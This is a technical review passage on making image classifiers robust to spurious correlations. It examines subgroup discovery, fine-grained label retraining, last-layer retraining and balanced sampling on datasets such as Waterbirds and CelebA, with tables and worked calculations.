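Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, the early signals in those images disappear, but its loss on held-out images can still help identify minority images. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that minority images remained overrepresented among the held-out images with the highest loss on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

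Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead blurs the training images, because memorized predictions should be more fragile than those that follow a shared rule, such as one based on the background. The test runs the network on each image before and after a fixed blur, with a kernel of 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. This divides every class in two. Kumar then retrains the network from its original starting point, sampling equally from the four subgroups.

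| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images flagged | 7.3% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| Test accuracy, ERM | 99.7% | 77.8% | 57.3% | 93.6% |
| Test accuracy, blur subgroups | 97.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| Test accuracy, true groups | 96.8% | 89.7% | 85.8% | 91.9% |

The test flagged 462 images, 169 of which belonged to the two minority groups. It found 70.4% of all minority images (its recall), and 36.6% of the images it flagged were in a minority group (its precision). JTT's published figures imply that the recall and precision of its error set were each slightly under 50%, counting both minority groups. Using the blur subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

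These results come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not try other blur sizes or compare the test with published methods under matched conditions. The evidence that the test works best after full training is preliminary. The choice of blur may also favour Waterbirds, because blurring removes the fine details that identify the bird but preserves the coarse colours that make a lake recognisable. If the shortcut were a small metal token, blurring could remove it, and the test might then flag the majority.

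Kumar argues that the low precision does little harm because the network only sees some majority images more often, whereas a missed minority image stays in a large subgroup and is rarely sampled. The paper doesn't test this claim, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Equal sampling draws a quarter of the training examples from each subgroup. With about 386 flagged landbirds and 3,296 unflagged ones, each flagged landbird appears about three times as often as in ordinary training, and each unflagged one about a third as often. A landbird on water that the test misses therefore has less influence than it would without any correction for the shortcut.

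False alarms lower the share of landbirds on water in training more than misses do because there are many more of them, although one additional miss would lower it about 1.6 times as much as one additional false alarm. Only 130 of the flagged landbirds are on water. With balanced sampling, landbirds on water therefore make up about 9% of training, up from 3.8% but far below the 25% that balancing the true groups would give. Finding the 54 missed images would raise this to only 10.5%, whereas eliminating the 256 false alarms would raise it to 25%.

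About half of the flagged waterbirds are true exceptions, and waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 13% of the training samples. The test accuracies fit this difference. Waterbirds on land gained 23.5 points, compared with 28.5 with true groups, while landbirds on water gained only 3.2, compared with 11.9. One run isn't enough to establish the cause, but low precision probably did more harm here than one would expect from Kumar's argument.

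### When a split does harm

A class can also be split by an attribute that did not cause the errors. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on a chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the gap to the classifier's use of chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, since men and women had them at different rates.

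Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the class is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the spurious attribute is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The spurious correlation held for 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of the other, but was absent from the test set. The other datasets contained coloured handwritten digits, CelebA faces and online comments. The researchers tested 15 ways of forming subgroups with GroupDRO and with equal sampling. They tested 12 with two methods that build the subgroups into the network, one by giving each subgroup its own output layer and the other by aligning the subgroups' internal representations. With three seeds per setting, they trained 306 models.

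Subgroups that combined the class with the spurious attribute raised the AUC by more than 0.10 in the best cases. Subgroups based on the second attribute alone lowered the AUC in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method, by up to 0.14 on the digits. Random subgroups usually lowered it too.

For GroupDRO and equal sampling, Alloula and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each value of the second attribute, for example for men and for women. The table shows the lower of the two accuracies and the gap between them, averaged over the datasets and both methods.

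| Subgroups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Class and second attribute | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Class and spurious attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Class and both attributes | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing by sex therefore did not close the gap between the sexes, while balancing by class and pacemaker roughly halved it. Using the second attribute clearly did not improve the results, though the small losses from using it are within the table's error bars.

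This is because equal sampling changes the proportions between subgroups but not within them. In these training sets, 12.5% of the examples contradict the spurious correlation. Sampling the sexes equally keeps that share at 12.5%, while sampling equally by class and pacemaker raises it to 50%. Alloula and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how close each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test distribution. The divergence stayed at 0.527 when grouping by the second attribute, fell to 0.113 with class and the spurious attribute, and reached 0 with all three. Across groupings, smaller divergences went with higher AUCs, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. This does not fully explain why some groupings reduced performance. For random subgroups, the researchers suspect that the methods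 train a worse classifier than ERM when the distribution stays the same.

LBC could run into this problem if its captions mention sex but not the pacemaker. Suppose a classifier relied entirely on the pacemaker and, within each class, was right for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. Sex would then have a spuriousness score of 0.17. "Pacemaker" would score 1 if the captions mentioned it, but without it, sex might have the highest score. LBC would then split each class by sex, which cannot weaken the shortcut.

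Other errors in the subgroups were less serious. Randomly halving each useful subgroup made no significant difference, which suggests that extra splits do little harm as long as the subgroups still separate the exceptions. GroupDRO and equal sampling lost accuracy when the researchers corrupted more than 10% of the group labels, but still beat ERM. Those label errors were random, whereas a captioner may consistently miss the same kind of image.

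### Checking a split

Cluster sizes are the easiest to check. Equal sampling would repeat the images in a five-image subgroup many times, and if one cluster contains nearly a whole class, the split has barely divided it. With LBC, the centre of each cluster also shows which attributes its images share. If every value in a centre is close to zero, that cluster probably collects images with nothing relevant in their captions. Accuracy should differ between the subgroups of a class, although the X-ray case shows that a difference doesn't prove the split has found the cause.

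Looking at sample images can suggest the cause. Yang and colleagues did this with Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad classes without known group labels. Their network mistook many frogs for insects, and the images in one of the two insect clusters shared a background of green leaves. They labelled the backgrounds of the insects and frogs by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for JTT. The comparison somewhat favours SPARE because its clusters had suggested what to label.

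A split should also stay similar when the random seed changes, both for k-means, whose result can depend on its starting centres, and for the initial classifier. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. Runs can be compared better by counting how often they agree on whether two images belong in the same cluster. A stable split may still be wrong, since a captioner that never mentions pacemakers will omit them in every run.

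The most direct way to check a split is with a small set of images that have group labels. With these, one can calculate recall, precision and what Ghaznavi and colleagues call group shift, the difference in the share of minority images between two parts of a class. In Kumar's split, about 51% of the flagged waterbirds and 2% of the others are on land, a shift of about 50 points. The shift for landbirds is 32 points.

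The labelled set can be small if it contains enough exceptions. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT with 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds and reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but with half as many images they reached 76.0%. Each class appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation set, so 119 images include about 13 waterbirds on land. The same number drawn at random from the training set would include one or two. It is therefore more efficient to label equal numbers from each subgroup and correct for the subgroups' sizes when estimating recall.

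## Retraining the classifier on fine-grained labels

With three subgroups per class, the two classes of Waterbirds become six labels. The initial network has only two outputs, so LBC has to replace its last layer.

### A larger output layer

An image classifier consists of a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and an output layer, which turns the features into one number per class. Zheng and colleagues keep the backbone of the ERM network and replace its output layer for $C$ classes with one that has $K \times C$ outputs. On Waterbirds, outputs 1 to 3 belong to landbirds and outputs 4 to 6 to waterbirds. They then train the backbone and the new output layer to predict the fine-grained label $g$.

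The loss is the usual cross-entropy, $-\ln P(g \mid x)$, where $P(g \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Since each label belongs to exactly one class $y$, this loss equals the sum of two terms:

$$-\ln P(g \mid x) = -\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(g \mid x, y)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the total probability on the outputs of the correct class, so the first term is an ordinary class loss. The new second term penalizes the network for confusing subgroups within the class.

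The new term can easily dominate the loss. Suppose the network gives a waterbird with label 6 a probability of 0.30 for that label, 0.60 for the other two waterbird labels and 0.10 for the landbird labels. The loss is 1.20, of which 0.11 comes from uncertainty about the class and 1.10 from uncertainty about the subgroup, even though the network gives the waterbird labels a total probability of 0.90.

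### Choosing a class from the outputs

To classify a new image, LBC finds the highest output, divides its index by $K$ and rounds up. If output 4 is the highest and $K$ is 3, the result is class 2. An alternative is to add up the probabilities of each class's outputs and take the class with the highest total.

The two rules can disagree, as in this invented case.

| | Three outputs | Highest | Total |
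|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Class 2 | 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

LBC would predict class 2, while summing the probabilities within each class gives class 1. If the probabilities are accurate, class 1 is correct 60% of the time. Summing also matches the training loss better, because the class term in that loss depends on the summed probability.

The highest-output rule puts a class at a disadvantage when the network is unsure which of that class's subgroups an image belongs to. This matters most if only one class is split. If that class has a total probability of 0.60 spread evenly over three outputs, each output gets 0.20, so the rule picks the other class with 0.40 on its single output. On CelebA, where the non-blond class may stay in one cluster, the rule could therefore favour "non-blond" in doubtful cases and make errors on blond men more likely.

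Zheng and colleagues don't compare the two rules, but Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) ran a test in a related setting. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with some of the images turned grey. Five classes were 95% colour in training and the other five were 95% greyscale, so colour became a shortcut. The test set contained every image in both versions, and ordinary training gave 88.5% accuracy on it. On the colour test images, a network trained only on grey images reached 93.0%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinarily trained one.

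Wang and colleagues then trained a network with 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and colour. Some versions divided each output by the frequency of its combination in the training data, which removes the advantage of the common combinations.

| Output layer | Rule for choosing the class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | highest output | 88.5% |
| 10 classes, rare combinations sampled more often | highest output | 89.1% |
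| 20 combinations, uncorrected | highest total | 87.3% |
| 20 combinations, corrected for frequency | highest output | 90.3% |
| 20 combinations, corrected for frequency | highest total | 90.3% |
| Separate 10-class layers for colour and grey | highest total before conversion to probabilities | 92.0% |

After the correction, choosing the class with the highest single output worked as well as choosing the class with the highest total. This is probably because colour is easy to recognize, so almost all of a class's probability falls on one of its two outputs. LBC's subgroups come from captions and can be much harder to tell apart, so the two rules may not perform equally well for LBC. The correction mattered more than the choice of rule, since without it the 20-output network did worse than ordinary training. Instead of dividing its outputs by frequency, LBC samples the subgroups of each class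 equally during training, which should have a similar effect.

### Whether finer labels help

Zheng and colleagues use the finer labels to teach the classifier that several attributes can lead to the same class, and to encourage it to find more robust features. It isn't clear that the loss does either. Nothing in it marks outputs 4, 5 and 6 as belonging together. For a given probability on the right label, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to another subgroup of the same class or to the wrong class.

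An objection to using fine-grained labels at all is that a network must recognize the background to tell waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land. The second term of the loss therefore rewards the network for keeping the feature it should stop using, and gives no extra reward for recognizing the bird.

But a network can keep a feature without using it to choose a class. Suppose one output stands for waterbirds on land and another for landbirds on land. A land background raises both, so the choice between them has to depend on the bird. With only one output per class, the network would have to give the background the same weight for every waterbird. Finer outputs could help in this way even if the backbone learned nothing new, provided the subgroups separate the backgrounds.

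Wang and colleagues' experiments mostly support this defence. They also tried to remove information about whether an image was in colour from a network's features, by training the network against a second model that predicted colour or grey from those features. Accuracy fell to about 84%, below ordinary training. When they trained a network on colour images only, so that colour could not serve as a shortcut, a simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell colour from grey images with 82% accuracy. Networks evidently keep such information even when training does not reward it, and removing it can damage features that the task needs.

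The best result in the table above nevertheless gives the objection some support. It comes from two separate output layers that share a backbone, each of which only has to tell the ten classes apart, not colour from grey. This design beat the corrected 20-output network by 1.7 points, though the two designs also combine their outputs differently, which may explain part of the gap. A similar version of LBC would have one output layer per cluster, each choosing among all the classes, but it would have trouble with any cluster that contained only one class.

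To test the finer labels on Waterbirds, Zheng and colleagues kept the original class outputs and left the rest of LBC unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell, though balanced sampling mattered more. This is the most relevant evidence that the enlarged layer helps, but it comes from one dataset.

They also ran a control to test whether the detected attributes alone explain the gain. They gave an ordinary network an extra layer that predicted the attributes in each image's caption, and trained this layer together with the class outputs. Worst-group accuracy was 71.7% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 45.7% for ERM. They conclude that the improvement comes from their algorithm rather than from the attributes alone.

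That conclusion is reasonable, but the control provides little evidence about the finer labels. It lacked spuriousness scores, subgroups and balanced sampling, and its attribute layer was not used to predict the class. The control does show that learning to recognize attributes is not enough to make a classifier robust, which weakens the argument from awareness. It also weakens the objection somewhat, because rewarding the network for recognizing attributes did not lower its worst-group accuracy.

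### Correcting for group frequencies

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also predicts groups instead of classes, but builds the correction for frequency into the loss. It starts from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, leaves the backbone unchanged, and trains only linear output layers, in three steps.

The method first trains a deliberately biased classifier. CLIP represents phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" in the same space as images, so the method can remove the directions that correspond to the class names from each image's features. It then trains the classifier on the remaining features. These have lost much of the information about the bird, so the classifier has to rely more on the background.

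The second step splits each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For two classes this gives four inferred groups. A new output layer learns to predict them with the loss

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(h_g(x) + \tau \ln \beta_g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(h_{g'}(x) + \tau \ln \beta_{g'})}$$

Here $h_g(x)$ is the layer's raw output, or logit, for group $g$, $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images, and $\tau$ is a setting close to 1. During training, the added term raises the scores of common groups relative to rare ones. Waterbirds has 62 times as many landbirds on land as waterbirds on land, so if the groups were the true ones and $\tau$ were 1, the term would be 4.1 higher for landbirds on land. To predict a waterbird on land, the layer would have to give that group a logit more than 4.1 above the logit for landbirds on land. Zhu and colleagues drop the added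 term after training, so rare groups keep the larger logits that the layer learned for them.

The third step adds up the logits within each class. Because the layer is linear, adding up its weights within each class gives the same result, so the finished classifier has one set of weights per class.

The theoretical argument concerns the *balanced group error*, the average of the error rates in all groups, with each group counting equally. By Bayes' rule, the probability of seeing an image $x$ in group $g$ is proportional to $P(g \mid x)/P(g)$. The error is therefore lowest if the classifier chooses, for each image, the class with the highest value of

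$$\sum_{g \in G(y)} \frac{P(g \mid x)}{P(g)}$$

where $G(y)$ is the set of groups in class $y$. This part of the argument is sound. It also implies that if LBC trained on all its subgroups equally often, the best rule for balanced error over those subgroups would be to sum the probabilities rather than take the highest.

The last step of the proof in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* is doubtful. It treats the corrected probability as proportional to the corrected logit, which is not true in general because the probability is an exponential of the logit. Adding logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the corrected probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01 for the two groups of one class, and 0.20 and 0.19 for those of the other. The first class has the higher total probability, 0.61 against 0.39, but adding logits would select the second because its product is higher, 0.038 against 0.006.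 The theory supports correcting for frequency, but not the method's exact rule. A low average error over the groups also doesn't guarantee a low error in the worst one.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. The following worst-group accuracies are for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone. MetaShift is a dataset of cat and dog images in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

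| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, class outputs | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Inferred groups, no frequency correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Frequency correction, class names not removed | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Full method with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Predicting groups helped even without the correction, which added another 30 points on Waterbirds and 62 on CelebA. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, finer outputs worked well only when something offset the unequal group sizes. The table doesn't include class outputs with an equivalent correction, so we can't tell from it how much the finer outputs contribute by themselves. Zhu and colleagues also chose their models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, which LBC's main setting doesn't allow.

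### The starting network

LBC normally starts from an ERM network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zheng and colleagues varied this starting point for a classifier trained on ImageNet-9 and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers often misclassify them. LBC reached 15.7% accuracy when it started from random weights, 39.7% from an ERM network trained from scratch, and 40.6% from the pretrained ERM network. The last two results differ by less than the pretrained version's standard deviation of 1.8 points. Pretraining mattered more on ordinary validation images, where it raised accuracy from 93.7% to 97.0%.

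The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain the failure from random weights instead of noisy scores. LBC's learning rate on ImageNet-9 is 0.0001, which suits adjusting a trained network. When Zheng and colleagues trained an ERM network from scratch, they started at 0.05, 500 times as high. If the random network trained with LBC's usual settings, it may not have learned much.

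Their results on NICO, the set of animals in varied settings, also suggest that good first scores are not essential and that a good backbone may matter more. With only 2,840 training images, they skipped ERM training and started LBC from the pretrained weights. The output layer had not yet learned the ten animals, so the first scores can't have meant much, yet LBC outperformed every other method in their comparison.

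### Labels that change during training

LBC recomputes the scores, clusters and labels before every round of training. On Waterbirds and CelebA there are 50 rounds, each with 20 batches of 128 images. Since cluster numbers are arbitrary, a cluster of waterbirds in forests might have label 6 in one round and label 4 in the next. The network would then be penalized for predicting the label it had just learned, and would have only 20 batches to adapt before the labels could change again.

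Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the output layer keeps changing, but argue that the network still gets better at recognizing classes because relabelling never moves an image to another class. Splitting the loss into a class term and a subgroup term supports their argument, since renumbering the subgroups of a class changes only the subgroup term.

Frequent renumbering could still cancel whatever the finer labels contribute. If the labels within a class were reshuffled at random in every round, the network could do no better than spread its probability evenly over that class's outputs. LBC would then amount to ordinary class training with balanced sampling. Starting k-means from the previous round's centres, or matching each new cluster to the most similar old one, would make the labels more stable, but the published algorithm does neither. It would be useful to know how often the numbering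 changes in practice, since this affects how to interpret the test with the original class outputs.

### Retraining only the last layer

LBC updates the whole network, but this may be unnecessary. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the hypothesis that an ERM network has already learned the features that define the classes, but its output layer gives too much weight to spurious features. If so, retraining only that layer on balanced data should be enough.

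*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original DFR procedure. DFR takes half of the validation set, with group labels, and discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves about 66 images per group. DFR then fits a new output layer to the backbone's features for these images, repeats this with ten random selections, and averages the results. It uses the other half of the validation set to choose the settings.

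LaBonte and colleagues tested versions that need fewer labels. One retrains the layer on held-out images balanced by class but not by group. Another, SELF, selects held-out images on which the finished network's predictions differ from those of an earlier version, and adjusts the layer on only those images. SELF needs class labels for as few as 20 held-out images.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
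|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | none | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | none | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| SELF | to choose a model | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| DFR, as first published | to retrain and to choose a model | 91.1% | 89.4% |

The Waterbirds results look better than they should because the held-out images come from the validation set, where each class appears equally often on land and water. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the backgrounds within them. On CelebA, whose validation set has the same imbalance as its training set, last-layer retraining with balanced classes falls almost 16 points short of DFR. When Zheng and colleagues compared methods without any group labels, DFR reached 77.4% on Waterbirds but only 46.0% on CelebA, about the same as ERM.

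LaBonte and colleagues found one improvement that doesn't depend on a better-balanced validation set. They split the training data at random, trained an ERM network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other with balanced classes. Across their benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over training on all the data with balanced classes. They have no explanation for the gain, which occurred even though both parts had the same group imbalance.

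DFR's results suggest that much of LBC's gain could come from the new output layer, and that LBC may not need the new features its designers propose it discovers. Training that layer on LBC's subgroups with the backbone fixed would test this. The closest existing evidence comes from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, which achieved its large gains with CLIP's backbone fixed.

### Using the scores without finer labels

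SPUME, the other method based on spuriousness scores, uses a form of meta-learning and has no subgroup outputs. It trains a network on many small tasks, and what the network learns from one set of images should carry over to another.

For each task, SPUME picks two attributes per class, favouring those with high scores. It then draws ten images of the class with the first attribute but not the second, and ten with the second but not the first. For example, the first set might show landbirds near horses and the second landbirds by the ocean. SPUME averages the backbone's features over each class's images in the first set to get a centre for that class. It assigns each image in the second set to the class whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the image's features. The loss depends only on these assignments. A backbone that represents landbirds mainly by their land backgrounds will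 do badly on landbirds by the ocean, and training corrects it. The finished classifier works the same way, with centres computed from the whole training set.

Zheng and colleagues report these accuracies for SPUME with each of two captioning models.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | SPUME, ViT-GPT2 | SPUME, BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 66.4% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| CelebA, worst group | 45.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
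| ImageNet-9, average | 90.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet-A, average | 24.9% | 44.3% | 42.5% |
| NICO, average | 75.9% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Part of SPUME's gain on Waterbirds comes from classifying by cosine similarity. An ERM network that did the same reached 75.5%, close to the 78.7% SPUME reached with random tasks.

With the same captioner, SPUME's worst-group accuracy is slightly below LBC's 87.3% on Waterbirds and slightly above its 81.2% on CelebA. SPUME also scores 3.7 points higher on ImageNet-A. The NICO results aren't comparable, because ERM scores only 42.6% in the version of the test used for LBC. The two methods also differ in their classifiers and training, so we can't tell from these results whether finer labels help LBC. SPUME does show that a method can make good use of the detected attributes without training the network to tell subgroups apart.

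## Sampling the subgroups in equal numbers

LBC also uses the subgroups to set how often each training image appears. Without this step, a subgroup of 56 images would contribute very little to the training loss, whatever label it had.

### The two balancing rules

Zheng and colleagues balance each batch in two ways. *Within-class balancing* draws the same number of images from every subgroup of a class and skips empty subgroups. *Cross-class balancing* sets the share of the batch that each class receives. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the subgroup sizes in class $c$, the class's share is

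$$\rho_c = \frac{\ln(\sigma_c+1)}{\sum_{c'}\ln(\sigma_{c'}+1)}$$

A batch of $B$ images then contains $B\rho_c/K$ from each subgroup of class $c$. Classes with more uneven subgroups get more of the batch, because Zheng and colleagues expect the reliance on spurious correlations to vary between classes. LBC draws with replacement, so it can draw the required number of images even from a subgroup that contains fewer.

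Suppose the clustering had recovered the true Waterbirds groups, with $K = 2$. The landbird subgroups have 3,498 and 184 images, so σ is 1,657. The waterbird subgroups have 1,057 and 56, so σ is 500.5. The logarithms are 7.41 and 6.22, which gives landbirds about 54% of the batch and waterbirds 46%. With 20 batches of 128 images per round and 50 rounds, the images would appear this often:

| Subgroup | Images | Draws per batch | Draws per image in one round | Draws per image in 50 rounds |
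|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 35 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 35 | 3.8 | 189 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 29 | 10.4 | 521 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 29 | 0.6 | 28 |

Ordinary sampling would draw every image about 0.5 times per round. In the balanced batches, half of each class is on water.

The rule for sharing the batch between classes measures unevenness in numbers of images rather than proportions. A class of 10,000 images split into 5,500 and 4,500 has a σ of 500, almost the same as that of the waterbirds, although its split is 55 to 45 and theirs is 95 to 5. A class with exactly equal subgroups has a σ of 0 and would get no draws. Exact equality is unlikely, but a class with subgroups of 500 and 502 images has a σ of 1, and alongside the waterbirds it would get only 10% of the batch. LBC could therefore draw too few images from a class just because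 k-means divided it evenly. A minimum share for each class would prevent this.

A class that stays in one cluster, as the non-blond class might on CelebA, is also a problem. If the empty clusters count as subgroups of size 0, σ is large and the class gets a large share, but with $K = 3$ its only non-empty subgroup fills only a third of that share. If they don't count, σ is 0 and the class disappears from training. Zheng and colleagues say they ignore empty subgroups, but not whether they do so when calculating σ.

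### How much of the gain comes from balancing

Zheng and colleagues tested four parts of LBC on Waterbirds by changing one at a time. They replaced within-class balancing with random draws from each class, cross-class balancing with equal draws from every subgroup, the finer outputs with class outputs, and the spuriousness scores with ones and zeros. Each change lowered worst-group accuracy, and replacing within-class balancing lowered it most.

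In the worked example, random draws within each class would give a batch only three or four landbirds on water and three waterbirds on land, so the background would still match the class in 95% of the images. By contrast, removing cross-class balancing would only change the draws from 35 and 29 per subgroup to 32 from each. If removing it affected accuracy by more than chance, the class shares produced by LBC's actual subgroups must have been much less equal than those the true groups would produce.

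Going back to class outputs reduced accuracy less, which suggests that balanced sampling contributes more to LBC's performance than training on finer labels does. The split is still essential, because LBC has to find the subgroups before it can balance them. But the test can't show how much of the total gain comes from each component, since the effect of one may depend on the others.

Some of the gain may come from balancing the classes, which doesn't require subgroups. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set but only 54% of the batches in the worked example, so LBC also brings the classes closer to balance. On the worst group, the class-balanced ERM networks in LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar's last-layer experiments did better than the ordinary ERM classifier in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, by 15.5 points on Waterbirds and 21.5 points on CelebA. The networks and training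 settings also differ, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of class balancing. Still, a class-balanced ERM classifier would have been a more informative baseline for LBC.

Idrissi and colleagues raised this issue before LBC existed. In their experiments, simple balancing rivalled the leading methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They concluded that both the benchmarks and the methods needed closer examination. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that class balancing was also important when retraining the last layer without group labels. Across four benchmarks, this retraining achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy with class balancing and 76% without it.

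### Discarding, repeating and reweighting

There are three common ways to balance subgroups: discarding images from the larger ones, drawing images from the smaller ones more often, and giving those images more weight in the loss. LBC uses the second. For $G$ subgroups of sizes $n_g$, equal sampling minimizes, on average, the loss

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

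Reweighting minimizes the same quantity by drawing images at random and multiplying each image's loss by $N/(G\,n_g)$, where $N$ is the number of training images. With the four true Waterbirds groups, the factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land.

A random batch of 128 images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and about 22% of batches contain none. Reweighting therefore gives this group no influence on some training steps and a large influence on others, whereas equal sampling includes it in every batch. This may be why Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025) got better results in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* by using their image weights to draw images than by applying them to the loss.

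Discarding images to make the subgroups equal in size wastes the most data. Balancing CelebA's true groups this way leaves 5,548 of its 162,770 training images. Discarding would also be risky with automatically found subgroups, because one cluster of five images would reduce every other subgroup to five.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a theoretical reason why discarding data can still work. For linear classifiers that separate the training data with the largest possible margin, they find that worst-group accuracy depends strongly on the tails of the data distribution. The boundary of such a classifier depends only on the examples closest to it. A large group will usually contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group. Discarding examples from the large group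 removes some of these extremes, whereas repeating images from the small group adds no new points and leaves the boundary where it was. It's less clear how far this applies to real networks, which may stop training long before they reach the largest margin.

### When repetition makes the worst group worse

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the choice between these approaches can matter a great deal in real networks. They balanced classes rather than groups. They trained ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They trained each network until the loss was close to zero, without early stopping.

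On CelebA and CivilComments, repetition and reweighting both caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the minority class, such as blond men in CelebA. If each pass draws as many images as the dataset contains, balancing the classes of CelebA by repetition shows the network each image of a blond person about 67 times in 20 passes. The network can then memorize the 1,387 images of blond men individually instead of learning what they have in common with those of blond women.

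Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA. It removes non-blond people, who are fairly evenly divided between men and women, and raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% without repeating any of them. But it performed poorly on Waterbirds, where the larger class also has a small minority group. Cutting the number of landbirds to match the waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water.

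Their remedy, *mixture balancing*, combines the two approaches. It discards images from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then repeats images from the smaller class until the two are equal in number. At a ratio of 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water would remain, and each waterbird would appear twice as often as each remaining landbird.

Mixture balancing did best on Waterbirds, with 81.1% worst-group accuracy compared with 79.9% for repetition, and on CivilComments, with 77.6% at a ratio of 3 to 1. On CelebA it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat discarding, which reached 74.1%. The gain on Waterbirds is small, given that the results are averages of three runs. The evidence that repetition can fail is stronger, because LaBonte, Hill and colleagues saw the same collapse on CelebA with two other types of image network.

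Idrissi and colleagues had obtained good results with repetition on the same datasets. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues attribute this to extensive tuning with group labels, and note that stopping training at the right time seems to prevent the collapse. Without group labels, it is harder to know when to stop.

True group labels don't remove the danger. Zhang (2025) balanced the true groups in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis at Georgia Tech. Repeating examples and reweighting them both still caused worst-group accuracy to fall sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, and reweighting also did so on MultiNLI. The image experiments used ResNet-50, as LBC did for Waterbirds and CelebA.

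LBC's short training may protect it from a collapse in accuracy on the smallest subgroups. Its 50 rounds on CelebA draw 128,000 images in total, fewer than the training set contains. If LBC recovered the true groups there, it would show each blond man about 25 times. On Waterbirds, it would show each waterbird on land more than 500 times. However, random cropping and flipping vary the image, and LBC's low learning rate limits the effect of each draw. Someone who trained LBC for much longer on another dataset could lose these protections, so it would be sensible to record held-out accuracy on the smallest subgroups throughout training to detect a collapse.

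Zhang's thesis also tests two explanations for why retraining only the last layer works so well. The first is that the held-out images preserve variation that the network has lost on its training images, and the second is that the retrained layer approaches the largest-margin solution. The experiments supported neither. The loss of variation appeared only after very long training, if at all, and the layer approached the largest margin too slowly to account for the gains. This weakens the case for applying Chaudhuri and colleagues' theory to real networks.

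The balance of the groups in the held-out data did predict success. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was above 0.99 on CelebA and CivilComments. An ERM network trained with the best form of class balancing also did as well as one with a retrained last layer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar could not explain why splitting the training data and retraining on one part helped. It may be at least partly because their ERM baseline used repetition, which lowers worst-group accuracy over long training.

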